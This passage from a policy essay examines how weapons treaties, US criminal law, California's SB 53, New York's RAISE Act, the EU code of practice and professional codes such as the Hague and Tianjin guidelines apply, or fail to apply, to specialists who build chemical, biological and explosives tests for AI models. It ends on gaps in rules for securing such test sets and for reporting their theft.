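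Neither treaty binds Anthropic or OpenAI directly, because only states can join, but each member has to forbid the same conduct by people and companies on its territory. The United States has done this with criminal laws on both kinds of weapon, and its courts decide what those laws cover. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors had used the chemical weapons law to charge a woman who spread irritating chemicals on a rival's car door, mailbox and doorknob. The Supreme Court held that Congress hadn't meant the law to cover an ordinary local crime. In a country with incomplete laws, a company might face no penalty for something a treaty clearly forbids.

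Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Nobody checks AI companies' computers under either treaty.

Explosives fall outside both treaties, but another US law covers them. It is a federal crime to teach someone to make a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends the lesson to be used for a violent federal crime, or knows that the student intends to use it for one. A company rarely knows what a user intends, but its position could change once an investigator has read the conversation and concluded that the user is planning an attack. If the company's managers then let the user continue, they would find it much harder to claim ignorance.

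### The new AI rules

Four recent sets of rules deal with dangerous AI models more directly. They mostly specify what companies must assess and disclose, and contain little about the people who do the assessing.

| Rules | Status in early December 2026 | Weapons covered | Staff vetting | Hazardous test material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | No rule | No rule |
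| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The same four | No rule | No rule |
| EU code of practice | In use; voluntary | The same four | Background checks for access to unreleased model weights | Security rules for outside evaluators |
| US executive order of June 2026 | In force; framework unpublished | None named | Insider-risk protections for models lent to the government | No rule |

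California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these larger developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Such risks include a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people in one incident. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation.

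That list does not include conventional explosives, so whoever takes Anthropic's chemical weapons and high-yield explosives job will do only part of the work under this law.

The law also exempts information that people can already get in "substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. This is almost the reverse of the argument in the *Progressive* case that public facts became dangerous because somebody combined them. If a model assembles an answer from thirty papers, someone will have to decide whether the separate papers are similar enough to the answer. Companies hire specialists to make this sort of judgement.

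Two provisions are relevant to earlier complaints about the companies. The first bars developers from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In principle, this covers exaggerating a danger for publicity as well as hiding one, but statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Under the second, a company that redacts a document it has to publish must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Readers should now find it easier to tell whether a safety report was redacted to protect trade secrets or to withhold weapons information.

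New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definition of catastrophic risk and its exception for public information. It gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It does not include California's protection for employees who assess these risks and report a danger.

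The European Union's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. They can show that they have done so by following a voluntary code of practice. Signatories must always assess four risks, one of which is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025, but Meta refused. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's duties on these developers in August 2026, though developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

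The code comes closest to regulating the specialists. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, lists protection against insider threats among the code's security measures. An appendix to the code calls for background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably gain, access to unreleased model weights. But a chemist who writes exam questions may never need the weights, so she could start work without a check even if she knows more about nerve agents than any of her colleagues. The code also requires outside evaluators to have relevant expertise and maintain strict security and confidentiality, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

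The US executive order behind the unpublished testing framework is the least relevant of the four to weapons specialists, despite the attention it has received. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* doesn't mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and its benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. It also rules out using its testing provisions to create a compulsory licence, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, treats the result as licensing in practice. The order calls for protection against insiders when companies lend the government a model, but this covers only the model, not the company's test sets.

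Federal testing for chemical and biological dangers depends mainly on separate agreements, which are also voluntary. Under these agreements, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates major developers' models before release for risks in biosecurity, chemical weapons and cybersecurity (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

The state laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A Senate draft from September 2026 would override state AI laws but let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Zhang and Henderson think the Atomic Energy Act may already prevent states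 from regulating nuclear information. That argument seems weaker against laws that mostly require companies to publish their plans than against one that would make them liable for a disaster.

### Professional codes

Professional codes apply to specialists personally, whoever employs them. A group of chemists from more than 20 countries wrote the Hague Ethical Guidelines in 2015 with support from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Under the guidelines, chemists should prevent the misuse of their knowledge as well as their materials, and report misuse to the authorities. They should also make sure that the people they supervise don't use chemicals or equipment for harm.

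The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines of 2021 do something similar for biologists. Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, developed the guidelines' ten principles. The principles call for scientists to look for risks at every stage of a project and to weigh the benefits of publishing against the dangers. Institutions also have responsibilities under the guidelines, so a biologist could reasonably ask her employer who reviews a risky test before she runs it.

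Both sets of guidelines support hiring specialists for protective work, and a specialist who carelessly left an answer key on a shared drive would fall short of both. But neither was written for AI companies, and neither carries penalties. A doctor can lose her licence for breaking medical ethics, whereas American chemists usually have no licence. Like the Asilomar principles of 2026, the guidelines are voluntary. Nuclear physicists have no code of comparable standing on weapons, although they are subject to much more law.

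Voluntary restraint has sometimes mattered a great deal. Quist describes how American physicists in 1940 withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never got enough of. That June a committee of scientists began reviewing papers on fission before publication. It withheld the sensitive ones but promised to publish them later with their original dates, so that the authors wouldn't lose credit for being first.

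That promise removed one of the main reasons to defy the committee. AI companies could do something similar for a specialist whose best work has to stay secret, such as letting an independent reviewer vouch for it to her next employer. But the physicists also had a common enemy and no investors waiting for a product.

### What no rule covers

The United States requires an FBI check for a technician who handles anthrax, but not for a biologist who writes an AI company's most detailed account of how someone might produce and spread it without handling the bacteria herself. Lawmakers designed the rules for germs and plutonium to control physical materials, and only nuclear law also controls knowledge itself.

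None of the new AI rules sets a standard for storing a hazardous test set, specifies who may copy it or requires a company to destroy it when it is no longer needed. If somebody stole the answer key to a chemical weapons test, US prosecutors could probably charge him with stealing a trade secret, as they did over Google's phone processor. But that offence depends on the secret's commercial value, and a threat model may be much more useful to someone planning to kill people than to a competitor.

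The company might not have to report the theft either. California's and New York's definitions of a critical safety incident cover stolen model weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, and they don't mention threat models or test sets. But the New York office that will administer the RAISE Act can consider additional reporting requirements, so it may be able to ask companies to report such thefts without a new law.
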